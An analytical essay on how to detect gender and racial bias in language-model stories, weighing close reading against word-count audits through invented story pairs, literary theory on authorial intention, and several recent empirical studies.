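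In Milo's story, the important presupposition is in "Next time, take the big boat". Even if Milo refused to take the big boat, the sentence would still presuppose that he will go out again. Other presuppositions are harmless. For example, the "again" in Mina's last sentence presupposes only that she has been out alone before, which readers already know.

The stories differ in focalization as soon as the fog comes down. Mina's story shifts to her uncle on the pier, who sees her boat "drifting in circles", and readers never learn what she sees or tries. Milo's story stays with him in the boat, where he can't see the oars. The next sentence mentions his aunt on the pier, but its important detail is the bell, which Milo can hear.

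Mina and Milo both decide to go, and both are called brave. After that, Mina only drifts, hugs her uncle and makes a promise, while her uncle rows, leads and fetches. "Led" counts once as an agency word in each story, but Mina is led by her uncle, while Milo is led by the sound of a bell and so presumably rows himself. A parser would catch this difference, and would also find that the female character does the hugging in both stories.

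In Propp's terms, Mina starts as the hero and ends in the princess's position, as the person someone else goes out to find. Her uncle takes over as hero and finishes her errand. Milo also needs help, but his aunt fills the role of helper, so he carries on as the hero. Both children get the same compliment about their kind hearts, but Milo also gets a bigger boat, and Mina gives up going out alone.

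Neither story explains how anyone found the lamb in the fog. The omission matters more in Mina's story, because the fog that defeats her gives no trouble to her uncle, who can see her boat from the pier. A symptomatic reader would ask how an explanation would change the story. If he had a compass, or forty years of practice, Mina could acquire his skill too, and her promise never to go out alone would make less sense. The story works better if readers take it for granted that uncles can do this.

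The endings also change the meaning of a sentence that the stories share. "She was brave, but fog came down" first sounds like praise followed by bad luck, but after Mina's promise it sounds more like a description of a rash child. The same sentence about Milo still sounds like praise, because his aunt's advice implies that the only thing wrong with his trip was the size of the boat. On this reading, the stories present courage as a mistake in a girl but a good start in a boy.

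A sensible parent could read the two stories the other way round. Rowing alone in fog can kill a child. Mina's uncle goes out to get her, but Milo's aunt stays on the pier, rings a bell and then talks about next time. Perhaps the boy's story is the worse one, because it treats his safety casually and implies that boys should face danger alone.

This rival reading explains Mina's promise well. It explains the lamb less well, since keeping Mina safe didn't require her uncle to finish the job without her. In both readings, a girl learns caution and a boy learns ambition from the same fog. The readings differ on which child this harms, and studying the words further won't settle that, because the answer depends on what someone thinks stories should do for children.

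As with any single pair, the difference may also be chance and have nothing to do with gender.

### Does it matter that nobody meant it?

People usually convey things on purpose, and a language model may have none. So one could object that Mina's story contains nothing to interpret, only words that a program calculated to be likely.

Critics argued about authors' purposes long before language models existed. Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946), in *The Intentional Fallacy*, held that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. They argued that a successful poem shows what the poet was trying to do, so a critic has to look elsewhere, such as in letters or diaries, only when the poet failed, and that search is biography. A poem belongs to the public because it is made of public language, and anyone can check a claim about it against grammar,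 dictionaries and the way people use words.

They demonstrated this on a John Donne poem in which a speaker asks a lover to part without a noisy display of grief. The poem contrasts the "moving of th' earth", which frightens people, with a greater movement of the heavens, which doesn't. Another critic had read the moving earth as the earth of the new astronomy, which travels round the sun. This reading was plausible because Donne's other writings show a strong interest in astronomy.

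Wimsatt and Beardsley argued from the poem's words that the movement of the earth in it is an earthquake. The earth's path round the sun is smooth, so it compares poorly with noisy grief, whereas an earthquake fits the floods of tears and tempests of sighs earlier in the poem. People in the poem also reckon what the movement "did and meant", in the past tense, as they would after an earthquake. What Donne liked to read about could not outweigh this evidence from the poem.

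The reading of "too" in Mina's story is an argument of the same kind, and it doesn't depend on what anyone intended. Wimsatt and Beardsley also advised readers to attribute the attitudes in a poem to its speaker before its author. A critic of generated text who follows this advice can argue that the narrator of Mina's story treats her as one more thing to fetch, without claiming that the model has any opinion of girls.

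Their argument has limits. They accepted that a poem comes "out of a head, not out of a hat", and denied only that the poet's intention is the standard for judging it. A sceptic could reply that a language model is much more like the hat. They also made an exception for practical messages, which succeed only if the recipient correctly infers the intention. Their argument therefore suits bedtime stories better than letters, although someone who signs and sends a model's letter presumably intends something by it.

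In "Against Theory" (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels rejected the idea of meaning without intention. *Against Theory, now with bots!* recounts and defends their best-known example, in which someone walking on a beach finds a stanza of Wordsworth in the sand, and then a wave washes up and leaves the next stanza. The walker may decide that some agent wrote it, perhaps the living sea or Wordsworth's ghost. Otherwise the marks are an accident, and Knapp and Michaels held that accidental marks only resemble words and mean nothing. They applied this to machines, writing that "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions".

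The critic Toril Moi objects that the walker cannot help recognising the marks as words, and even as a poem. *Against Theory, now with bots!* replies that anyone who reads the marks has already assumed that someone meant them. If so, people who read Mina's story treat it as intended, whether they admit it or not, but this does not tell them how to read it. *The Dead End of Intentionalism* similarly argues that if reading always means reading for intention, it makes no sense to ask whether critics ought to read that way.

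A language model is also not much like a wave. A wave that left two stanzas of Wordsworth would be an astonishing coincidence, whereas engineers train a model on human writing so that it will write about a lamb when someone asks for one. Knapp and Michaels could answer that the intentions belong to the engineers or to the person who made the request, although none of these people chose the word "too". *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) suggests that responsibility for such text may be spread across developers, the algorithm, the training texts and the design of the system. It concludes that readers have more work to do, including asking how the text may reflect biases in the training data or the design.

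Several recent writers think critics can still study a text that has no author. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025), a study of audio programmes from Google's NotebookLM, responds to Knapp and Michaels that intention may be gone "but everything else remains", including the text and the people who receive it. In *Surface Reading LLMs* (2025), Bajohr argues that scholars can study the style of generated text without first deciding whether machines are conscious, because the text's surface is what people encounter.

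This seems right for judging what a story conveys. When a parent reads Mina's story aloud, the words have their ordinary English meanings, and the child will hear that the uncle "fetched the lamb too". Similarly, the cookbook's contributors may have been following custom, with no wish to put women second, but the women's names still come second.

Explaining why the model wrote the story is harder. Duman, van Heerden and Bas (2026), in *The question of AI authorship*, connect generated text with Roland Barthes's claim that the author is dead, and suggest that an AI author is dead from the start because no consciousness lies behind its words. They add that models inevitably echo the cultural and ideological assumptions in their training data. That may be true of a model's output in general, but it doesn't show which assumption, if any, produced a particular sentence. Bunz (2026), in *On the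 Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, argues that the meaning a model calculates relates to the world in a fundamentally different way from human meaning, even when the two look alike on the surface. A reader might reasonably suspect a habit of thinking about girls if a human author had written "too", but the word is much weaker evidence of such a habit when it comes from a model.

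Close readers also tend to assume that every word is there for a reason. Wimsatt and Beardsley compared the irrelevant parts of a poem to lumps in a pudding, which a successful poet removes. Models choose their words partly at random, and often nobody revises the result, so some details in a generated story may be irrelevant. If "too" disappears when someone repeats the request, an interpretation that depends on it applies only to that one story. The uncle who finishes the errand and the promise never to go out alone again are better evidence about the model if they keep appearing in stories about girls and not in stories about boys.

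## What have close readings of model stories found?

Few researchers have published close readings of stories by language models, and chatbots change faster than journals publish. The main readings cover chatbots from 2023 to early 2026, and nobody appears to have published one for the models of late 2026. The newest large study of model stories, by Muthukumarana and colleagues, counts words instead.

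*Generative AI and the politics of visibility* (Gillespie, 2024), one of the earlier studies, combined reading with counting. Gillespie tested ChatGPT, Google's Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing AI in March and April 2023, sending each of five prompts to each tool fifty times. Gillespie and research assistants then read the 954 usable responses and sorted them by hand. Press reports often judged a chatbot by a single answer, which Gillespie considered too little evidence.

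One prompt asked for a story about two people who fall in love and live happily ever after, without mentioning their genders. Of the 198 stories, only one was clearly about a queer couple. The lovers' jobs also followed gender stereotypes, with 41 male and 7 female software engineers, and 50 female and 7 male graphic designers.

Another prompt, about a couple whose parents object to their marriage, also produced just one clearly queer couple in 200 stories. That was the only story in which the parents objected to the couple's sexuality. Someone only counting queer couples would record the story as a small gain for representation and miss that the couple's sexuality is the problem in the plot.

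Reading the stories doesn't always explain a count. A third prompt asked for a story about someone who faces discrimination at work and then goes home to cook a favourite meal. In 195 of the 200 stories, the main character was a woman. Gillespie suggested that the stories treat discrimination as a woman's problem, or perhaps cooking as a woman's comfort. The stories can't show which, because the prompt always asked for both. Running the prompt again without the meal would help to separate the two explanations.

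### Fifteen stories with a fixed cast

Raffini and colleagues relied much more on literary criticism. They used their adaptation of Propp's roles to generate fifteen stories, five each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but did not specify the model versions. The prompt set a length of about 500 words and left the setting and tone open. It required physical and psychological descriptions of five characters: a main character, a villain, a helper, a "desired character" and a dispatcher, who sends the main character off.

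The prompt also listed five plot phases from a scheme for plays by the nineteenth-century German writer Gustav Freytag: "Exposition, Rise, Climax, Return or Fall, Catastrophe". For each story, Raffini and colleagues filled in a form about how well it followed the prompt, what its characters were like and what gender biases it contained.

Their findings about the cast are simple tallies. They report percentages for each role, which correspond to roughly these numbers of characters:

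| Role | Male | Female | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main character | 4 (27%) | 11 (73%) | 0 |
| Villain | 15 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Helper | 10 (67%) | 5 (33%) | 0 |
| Desired character | 7 (47%) | 7 (47%) | 1 (6%) |
| Dispatcher (missing from two stories) | 8 (62%) | 5 (38%) | 0 |

Raffini and colleagues conclude that the casts favour men, who make up 61% of all characters. Nearly all of this imbalance comes from the villains. Without them, there are about 29 men and 28 women.

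The all-male villains are the most convincing of these results. If a coin toss had decided each villain's gender, all fifteen would be men about once in 33,000 tries. The 73% figure for female main characters is less informative because it combines very different results from the three chatbots. All ten main characters from Gemini and Claude were women, but only one of ChatGPT's five was.

The stories also resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than fifteen independent stories would, which weakens the coin-toss comparison too. Gemini named its heroine Elara all five times. Claude kept writing crime plots in which a woman guards something, such as a library, a lighthouse or a set of incriminating documents. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* describes the same repetition on a larger scale, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all repeatedly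 writing about lighthouse keepers, clockmakers and a man called Elias Thorne.

The high share of heroines doesn't carry over to other requests. Finkley and colleagues found that models from the same three companies wrote almost no female animals. They cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women even in some male-dominated fields, perhaps because of efforts to avoid bias. Similar efforts might explain the heroines, but nobody has tested this.

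Raffini and colleagues' tallies are also inconsistent. In their table of characters by chatbot, the one desired "character" that is an object appears in a Gemini story. In their text, it appears in a ChatGPT story, and their discussion of the plots describes two such objects, both in ChatGPT stories. With only fifteen stories, reclassifying one character changes a role's percentage by almost seven points.

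### How the stories describe women and men

The female characters were often graceful, pale or slim, and several were small or injured but mentally tough. Many of the men were burly or scarred. Men who weren't strong tended to be lame or elderly, and were often wise. Raffini and colleagues class these findings as qualitative, though counting adjectives could have revealed most of them. The evidence of bias is that the characters' looks differ by gender, not that the stories describe women's looks, since the prompt required a physical description of every character.

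Their reading of the heroines goes beyond counting. Heroines who are both beautiful and determined remind them of those in recent Disney films, who follow their convictions instead of waiting for a prince. They welcome the change but argue that this ideal also becomes a stereotype when almost every heroine fits it. They found less change in the male characters, who were mostly still rescuers or villains.

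Raffini and colleagues also compared what the main characters do. The heroines climb ridges, escape threats, confront enemies and make difficult moral choices, while the heroes fix, destroy, confront and save. The researchers see two kinds of agency, with women enduring and men intervening physically.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because "confront" belongs to both groups. All four heroes also come from ChatGPT, while ten of the eleven heroines come from Gemini or Claude, so the apparent difference between men and women could be a difference between chatbots. Raffini and colleagues found a wider range of personalities among the men, from cruel to gentle, but this may reflect the characters' roles, since all the villains are men and villains are usually cruel.

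### Heroines who still need rescuing

Their most interesting findings come from reading the plots. Judged by its main characters, Gemini looks like the opposite of sexist, because all five are women. But Raffini and colleagues argue that the plots still depend on men:

| What happens in Gemini's story | How Raffini and colleagues interpret it |
|---|---|
| The heroine flees the villain, and the man in the desired role saves her. | A man rescues a woman, as in a traditional tale. |
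| The heroine faces the villain, and a mysterious messenger stops the fight. | The same bias |
| A female ship's captain tries to save a man and fails. Everyone dies. | The story seems to suggest that the bias cannot be overturned. |
| An aspiring artist finds courage through a successful male artist. | A man acts as her guide. |
| The heroine longs for a woman named Lyra. | An exception |

A count of main characters would miss the first plot. A parser that collects the heroine's verbs might miss it too, because she could run, hide and fight throughout the story before a man ends the danger. This plot is a real example of the problem in the invented story of Mina, whose uncle finishes her errand.

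Close reading can also find less bias than a tally would, as it does in ChatGPT's stories. In two of the four stories with a hero, he rescues a woman, once his sister and once a love interest, and a count of rescues would include both as stereotypes. At the end of one story, though, the rescued woman tells the hero, "You didn't save me. You only broke the cage." Raffini and colleagues think this line challenges the whole idea of the rescue. The other woman stays with her rescuer, but "her eyes often searched the woods", which the researchers take as a sign that she wants something else.

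The second interpretation is more speculative than the first. Lira disputes the rescue in her own words, whereas Lys only looks at some trees and could just as well be watching for the villain. One sentence isn't enough to tell why she is looking, though the rest of the story might make it clear.

Besides the heroine, Claude's stories included other women with knowledge or authority, such as a naval historian, a professor and a police inspector. But a man typically stepped in to protect the heroine when the conflict became physical. Raffini and colleagues still judged Claude the least prone to narrative bias, and their summary lists only ChatGPT and Gemini as affected by bias in the plot. They add that Claude's result may be partly due to its repetitive crime plots, in which everyone joins forces against the villain.

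### Could a story have counted against the pattern?

The ship's captain is the most doubtful case. Raffini and colleagues count it as bias when a man saves a woman, but they also take a woman's failure to save a man as a sign that the bias is too strong to reverse. They interpret a similar failure differently in ChatGPT's only story with a heroine, where a man joins the fight to help her and loses. They describe that story as more complex than the ones with male heroes.

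The captain's failure also has a simpler explanation. The prompt told the chatbot to end with a "Catastrophe". Freytag used this word for the final phase, in which the hero's fate is fulfilled, but most people use it to mean a disaster. The chatbot may just have been following the prompt when it ended the story with everyone dead.

Some stories counted against the pattern. Raffini and colleagues accept the story about Lyra as an exception, and they credit Claude for its collaborative plots. But they don't provide a rule, fixed before the reading, for what would count as a woman succeeding.

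One possible rule is to record who ends the danger in each story. Under that rule, Raffini and colleagues' summaries of the Gemini stories show one rescue by a man, one by a messenger who is apparently male, and one story in which everybody fails. Their summaries of the other two don't cover how the danger ends. But they write that the captain's story is the only one where no man intervenes in the conflict, so men may have intervened in those two as well.

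Even four rescues out of five would show gender bias only if heroes were rescued less often than heroines. The prompt requires a helper, so somebody is likely to help the main character whatever their gender. Raffini and colleagues report that all four heroes had male helpers, but not whether those helpers rescued any of them. Asking each chatbot for equal numbers of heroes and heroines would have made it possible to compare rescue rates.

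Raffini and colleagues also had no human-written stories for comparison. People given the same prompt might write just as many male rescuers, in which case the models would be repeating a human habit, not making it worse. The researchers do not report how many people read each story or how often those readers agreed.

The reading of Gemini's first story could still be right. A woman can be the main character of a story and still depend on a man to resolve it, and a count of main characters won't detect that. Fifteen stories can show that this happens, but not how often, or whether it happens more to women than to men.

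### When strength is the stereotype

In *Yet another algorithmic bias*, Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues (2025) studied a larger collection and looked at race as well as gender. The idea for the study came from an earlier test in which ChatGPT wrote a story about a bank robbery. When asked what the characters might look like, it described three men with dark or tanned skin and a light-skinned woman whose appearance would "contrast with criminal activity".

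For the new study, they gave models the prompt "Write a short story about a Black/white woman" in 2024, choosing one race each time. They used Meta's Llama 3 (8B and 70B), OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o (with and without its editing window, Canvas), and Sabiá-2 and Sabiá-3, which specialise in Portuguese. This produced 82 stories, 48 in Portuguese and 34 in English.

They analysed the stories in five steps, which they call layers:

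1. Read all the stories and note the main themes.
2. Extract passages that express those themes.
3. Compare the passages across stories, models and languages.
4. Choose reference passages to represent the meanings that keep recurring.
5. Explain those meanings through history and relations of power.

In the second step, for example, they extracted a sentence in which a Black character reflects that she is writing her own "story of struggle and resistance" to tell her children and grandchildren. They interpreted it as making her a role model, and grouped it with similar sentences from other stories under the theme of inspiration.

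The researchers found three themes in the stories about Black women: ancestry, inspiration and resilience. A typical heroine inherits strength from ancestors who survived slavery, faces racism and becomes an example to her community. The stories about white women focused on self-discovery, new beginnings and belonging. Emily leaves her office job to study art, for instance, and Eliza finds peace in a small town by the sea.

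Stories about Black and white women can differ subtly. In one GPT-4o story, Amara, who is Black, feels her grandmother's strength and speaks "for the generations before her and the ones to come". In another, Eleanor, who is white, leaves a library with a letter about a love that her grandmother kept secret. A count of family words could treat the two women alike because both feel close to a grandmother. But Amara's grandmother connects her to a people with a shared history rather than to one person's private life, as Eleanor's does.

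Bonil and colleagues object that Black women almost always get stories like Amara's, while white women get stories about starting again. They don't object to Amara's story by itself. A dictionary audit could easily miss this pattern, or even count it as favorable to Black characters, because words such as "strength", "determination" and "courage" would raise their agency scores.

In *Dismantling the Discursive Representation of Women in AI-Generated Life-Changing Narratives*, Sudajit-apa (2025) combined word counts with an analysis of grammar and found something similar in forty articles that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote for women's magazines. The articles kept calling women powerful and independent but tended to leave out what they did, partly because of the grammar. "She is powerful" describes a quality, and "her transformation of the company" turns an action into a noun, so readers don't learn what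 she specifically did from either phrase.

Bonil and colleagues' conclusions would be easier to check if they reported counts. They write that ancestry appears in "almost all" the stories about Black women but don't report how many of the 82 stories are about Black women or how many contain each theme. One analyst read the stories and discussed the reading with a team of linguists and computer scientists. Bonil and colleagues give no agreement score and reject exact replication as a standard for interpretive work.

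Every story is about a woman, so the study shows how the models' stories about Black women differ from those about white women, but not which differences depend on gender. Stories about Black men might also focus on ancestors and resistance. To find out, someone would have to request the same stories about Black and white men.

The wording of the prompt also matters. "A Black woman" can sound like a request for a story about being Black, while "a white woman" may not suggest a story about being white. Human writers might react to the prompt the same way.

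One of Bonil and colleagues' interpretations depends on a presupposition. In a Sabiá-2 story, white attackers surround a woman named Ana and throw stones at her, believing that "their racial superiority gave them the right" to be violent. The researchers object that the sentence supports the idea of racial superiority, and that a word such as "supposedly" would have helped. The grammar supports their objection, because the sentence presents the right to be violent as the attackers' belief but makes their racial superiority sound like a fact.

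But the superiority may be part of what the attackers believe. People can write "he thinks his psychic powers will save him" without believing in psychic powers. The previous sentence in Ana's story calls the attackers arrogant and prejudiced, so most readers would probably conclude that the narrator rejects their views. The wording is careless, but it's only weak evidence that the story endorses racism.

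### Asking a model to remove the bias

Bonil and colleagues also tested whether models could find and correct these problems. They asked each model whether its text contained any bias, then told it to rewrite the text to remove the bias.

One of the texts was a GPT-4o story about Amina, who leaves her fishing village to work as a tailor in Lagos. According to the model's feedback, a breeze from the "Atlantic" might put off readers who don't know that coast, and contrasting a "bustling city" with the village's "dusty roads" might make cities seem superior. In its revision, the model removed "bustling", replaced the dusty roads with "her small village" and changed Lagos to "the city". It then flagged its own new wording, because a future "beyond reach from her small village" might sound negative about rural life.

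The model's revision kept the part that Bonil and colleagues would have changed. In both versions, Amina wants to show her younger cousins and the village girls that "the world had room for their ambitions too". She is still a role model, though the setting is less specific. The revision would pass a check for whether the model had removed the words it flagged, but a reader has to compare the two versions to see that the story has the same meaning.

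The prompts asked about "any bias" without explaining what the readers had found, so GPT-4o had to guess, which was harder than fixing a known problem. The experiment shows that the model didn't identify the problem the readers had found, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have fixed it. GPT-4o might have managed that if it had been told clearly not to make Amina represent anybody but herself.

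Vague instructions to avoid stereotypes have failed elsewhere too. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes stories about Indigenous people in which models kept making the characters guardians of the environment, even when prompts asked for no stereotypes. Like ancestral strength, this role is flattering, which may make it harder to recognise as a stereotype.

### Men with plans and women with feelings

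In the most recent of these readings, a South African opinion article for the news site Daily Maverick titled *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) argue that chatbots give men futures and women feelings. The article's introduction mentions 112 story prompts, but according to the underlying study, *Insidious by Design* (2026), 96 asked for stories and the other 16 asked about economic development.

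McKenna and Tshuma collected the stories from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026. They mostly used the free versions and don't give model numbers. They asked each chatbot to complete two openings for twelve names. In one, the character gets out of bed; in the other, the character collects a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification, and can't wait to tell the family.

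McKenna and Tshuma looked at each character's circumstances, and at which characters were given plans and institutions and which were given feelings and relationships. In a ChatGPT story, Schalk, an Afrikaner man, has a timeline that runs from a family celebration that night to joining an engineering society in February. The researchers included their own names among the twelve character names, and in a Grok story Nompilo Tshuma wakes with a "familiar weight in her chest" and the plot centres on a text message from a former lover. They found Grok's prose about Nompilo beautiful, perhaps better than its prose about the men, and argue that its quality makes it harder to notice that the story gives her no future.

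These two stories differ in more than the character's gender, though. Judging by their details, Schalk's follows the opening about the certificate and Nompilo's follows the one about getting out of bed. A school-leaver with a new certificate has reason to plan the next year, whatever their gender. The characters also differ in ethnicity, and all three Afrikaner names in the study belong to men, so we can't tell from it what the chatbots would write about an Afrikaner woman.

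The stories about Black men complicate the contrast between men who plan and women who feel. Mthokozisi Sithole has a notebook containing a business idea, some half-written poems and lists of goals that seem impossible. McKenna and Tshuma use him to illustrate a racial difference, because he dreams of escaping hardship while Schalk moves easily between institutions. The study gives no details of the eight stories about Trevino Naidoo, an Indian man, though these might have helped to separate race from gender.

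Two Grok stories that do seem to share the certificate opening make a better comparison. Schalk has a full bursary to study mechanical engineering and a list of plans for the year. Jean, whom Grok made a woman although the name could also be a man's, has three distinctions. Her mother drops a wooden spoon and hugs her, and Jean promises to stay at "this same table, annoying you all just like always". She also plans to run free workshops on managing money, but that is a plan to help other people. The two stories support a milder form of the claim that "men get futures and women get feelings".

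Some of the differences depend on what information the chatbot has about the user. When McKenna and Tshuma gave ChatGPT the name Sioux McKenna without any context, it wrote about a woman in a flat overlooking Central Park who dreams of a mysterious man. When McKenna logged in and tried again, the character became a South African education researcher who drinks rooibos tea and works on her students' theses. *The AI Fiction Paradox* reports preliminary findings that the same model writes very different fiction depending on how people access and prompt it. A result from one ChatGPT user may not apply to others, even on the same version.

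The strongest evidence in the study is about the parents, who are minor characters. In nearly all the stories, the fathers are stoic. They spend their time in the shed, smell of engine oil and nod quietly at good news. The mothers cry, hug people and explain what the moment means. The choice of names and the two openings can't easily explain this difference, because both parents react to the same child in the same story. McKenna and Tshuma don't count how often the parents behave this way, but another reader could by listing what each parent does in the 48 certificate stories.

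The fathers of the Black male characters were often dead or missing. McKenna and Tshuma connect this to decades of official reports in the United States and South Africa about supposedly broken Black families. Counting parents could reveal the missing fathers, but it would take a reader to notice that the mothers in these stories then do all the comforting.

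## Do readers and word counts agree about the same stories?

Raffini, Bonil and their colleagues closely read stories by language models and found rescues and role models that a word count would probably miss. They did not test this by running a word count on the same stories. Muthukumarana and colleagues did compare the two methods. They counted words in tens of thousands of bedtime stories, then had three people read fifty matched pairs and compare the stories as wholes.

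### Half a word per story

Each prompt introduced the storyteller (a grandmother, an uncle, a teacher), gave the child's gender and the family's country of origin, and asked for a story of 100 to 200 words. The prompts covered 12 storytellers and 35 countries, and were given to 16 models, from a very small version of Llama 3.2 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. After removing refusals and failed outputs, Muthukumarana and colleagues had 62,873 stories. The prompt specified the listener's gender but not the hero's, so a story told to a daughter could be about a boy or a fox.

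They counted words from published lists and compared stories that shared a model, a storyteller and a country. The last column of this table comes from log-rate ratios adjusted in that way:

| Type of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Adjusted difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
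| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

There was only about one career word for every 200 stories, which makes the career difference less dramatic than it looks. The other differences are small within any one story. The totals imply an average length of about 186 words, with roughly 6.0 agency words in a daughter's story and 6.5 in a son's, a difference too small for a parent to notice.

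The pattern's consistency is better evidence that it is real. One model produced too few usable stories to judge. In all 15 others, the ratio of agency words to communion words was higher for sons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The ratio was 16.3% higher for sons overall and about 49% higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Muthukumarana and colleagues pooled the models, they found more agency words and fewer communion words for sons with every storyteller and in every country, though the agency difference almost vanished for families from the Philippines. The storyteller's gender had little effect on either difference, but sociability words were 11% rarer for sons when the storyteller was a woman and 18% rarer when the storyteller was a man.

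The models reached the same imbalance in different ways. GPT-4.1 used agency words about equally often for sons and daughters but gave sons fewer communion words, while Gemma 3 12B gave sons more agency words and about as many communion words. The possible concern is therefore timid stories for daughters with Gemma and cold stories for sons with GPT-4.1.

Some word counts can't be interpreted without reading the stories. Words for immoral behaviour were 19% more common in bedtime stories for sons. That could be because those stories have more wicked kings for the hero to defeat, or because more of their heroes tell a lie and regret it.

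Muthukumarana and colleagues also looked for a cause inside a small Llama model. They could identify the child's gender from the model's internal activity almost perfectly. But replacing some of that activity with activity from a prompt about a child of the other gender didn't reliably change the rates of agency and communion words more than a random change of the same size did. The experiment therefore could not establish how the model's information about gender affects the story.

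### Three people and fifty pairs

For the second part of the study, three annotators (people who apply fixed categories to a text) each read the same fifty pairs of stories. They were told to read both stories in full and compare how the characters come across, what they do and the overall message, ignoring individual keywords and writing quality.

They compared the stories on five criteria. Agency, for example, covered initiative, independent decisions, persistence and influence over events, while ability covered skill, planning and solving problems. They scored each criterion from −2 (much more in story A) to +2 (much more in story B), with 0 for no real difference, and cited brief evidence from the text where they could.

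The invented stories of Mina and Milo show how such a score can differ from a count. The count shows no difference in agency between them, but an annotator who noticed that Mina drifts in circles while Milo gets himself home would probably give Milo's story +1 or +2 for agency.

Muthukumarana and colleagues compared the median of the three scores for each pair with the difference in word rates between the son's story and the daughter's. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the fifty pairs fall in the same order on both measures.

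| Criterion | Correlation between annotators and count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Communion | 0.672 | 0.466 to 0.813 |
| Agency | 0.249 | Includes zero |
| Family | 0.120 | Includes zero |
| Ability | 0.044 | Includes zero |
| Career | Not meaningful | Only two words matched |

A correlation of 0.672 for communion means that if we picked two of the fifty pairs at random and asked in which one the son's story has the bigger lead, the annotators and the count would give the same answer roughly three times in four. For agency they would agree a little under six times in ten, and for ability about half the time.

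The communion result held up in a check for repetition. Some of the fifty pairs shared the same model, storyteller and country. Keeping only one pair from each combination left 37 pairs, with a correlation of 0.598.

The annotators mostly agreed with one another, so careless or erratic scoring probably doesn't explain the low figures. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, was between 0.758 and 0.797 for agency, communion, ability and family. Three people could therefore reach similar conclusions about which of two stories had more agency, even though the agency count gave those conclusions little support.

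Agreement about careers was higher, at 0.850, but this is based on only 13 pairs. The eight words on the career list, taken from research on word associations, matched only twice in the hundred stories. A story can describe a fisherman's whole day of work without using a word like "salary".

Muthukumarana and colleagues also gave the fifty pairs and the same criteria to an OpenAI model, GPT Astra-6. They measured its agreement with the annotators' middle scores using weighted kappa, which also corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa ranged from 0.184 to 0.359 on the four criteria with enough data. Because kappa and alpha are different measures, the size of the gap between model and people is uncertain, but 0.184 is poor agreement. On this evidence, a model given the same instructions as the annotators cannot replace them.

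### Why warmth may be easier to count than agency

One possible explanation is that warmth shows in a story's vocabulary, whereas agency depends on who does what to whom. A story full of "gentle", "share" and "hug" is probably warm whichever character does the hugging, but one full of "led", "brave" and "decided" may be about a girl who leads or a girl who follows someone brave. Muthukumarana and colleagues did not test this interpretation of the correlations.

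Other research makes it plausible that readers and word counts would disagree about the same story. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) uses a list of nearly 2,000 verbs, each labelled for how much agency it gives its subject. For example, X is in control in "X searched for Y" but not in "X waited for Y". The list works only with a parser to identify each verb's subject, and a plain word count doesn't use one.

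*Verbs are associated with agency* (Pietraszkiewicz and Formanowicz, 2023) also links agency to grammar. People rated verbs as more agentic than nouns, and texts with more verbs had more agency words but not more communion words.

Nearby words can also reverse the meaning of an agency word. Nikadon, Suitner and colleagues (2025) argue in *BERTAgent* that word counts miss this, and they trained a language model on texts that people had rated for agency. In its published examples, BERTAgent scores "striving to achieve my goals" at 0.73 and "struggling to achieve my goals" at −0.67. A word list that included "achieve" and "goals" but not "striving" or "struggling" would score the two phrases the same. In four validation studies, BERTAgent measured agency better than earlier tools did.

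The agency and communion lists, however, come from *The big two dictionaries* (2019), whose validation studies found that both lists corresponded with people's ratings. The agency list therefore reflects people's judgments to some extent in some kinds of text. It may do worse on bedtime stories, or it may be too coarse to rank pairs of stories that differ only slightly.

The failed counts may have done poorly because there were fewer words to count. The average daughter's story contained about nine communion words, six agency words, four ability words and one family word. If most stories have one family word or none, many will tie on the count even where an annotator sees a difference. Having so few words could explain much of the family result and perhaps some of the ability result, but six agency words per story should have been enough for the agency count to do better than 0.249 if the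 words were good evidence of agency.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by crediting each verb to its subject and recalculating the correlations. If agency then matched the annotators' scores much better, the original poor match came from ignoring who did what. Getting the same improvement from longer stories, with no change to the method, would mean the original stories had too few words. Muthukumarana and colleagues suggest evaluating individual characters in future work.

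The balance between agency and communion in the word counts correlated moderately (0.492) with the same balance in the annotators' scores. That is encouraging for the paper's main result, which concerns this balance. But the correlation may come mostly from communion, which is only half of the balance.

### Which of them is right?

A low correlation between the annotators' ratings and the word count doesn't show which is wrong. People bring their own stereotypes to a story. An annotator might see a girl who carries a lamb home as kind and a boy who does the same as brave, an error that counting words from a list can't introduce. All three annotators were native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 with a background in engineering, so they may share assumptions that other people would not. Muthukumarana and colleagues don't report whether the annotators knew which story was for the daughter, and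 the stories themselves could have revealed it.

Fifty pairs are also too few for precise estimates. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.249 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to about 0.5, so the agency count might be worthless for this purpose or moderately useful.

The scores capture less than a close reading would. An annotator who noticed the "too" in "fetched the lamb too" could only record it as a point or two for agency, and had no way to record the argument that the heroine's story treats courage as a mistake. Both the word lists and the annotators also covered all the characters, not just the hero, so a fearless grandmother could raise the agency score of a story about a timid boy.

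The most important omission is whether the annotators found more agency in the sons' stories. Muthukumarana and colleagues report how well the annotators' scores correlate with the counts, but shifting every score one point towards the daughters would leave that correlation unchanged. The annotators may have found a larger gender difference than the counts show, a smaller one, or none.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that people and word lists judge agency differently, but it is not yet evidence that people find more bias. It also means that the 8.5% figure shows only that stories for sons use more agency words, and whether the heroes of those stories have more agency is still unknown.

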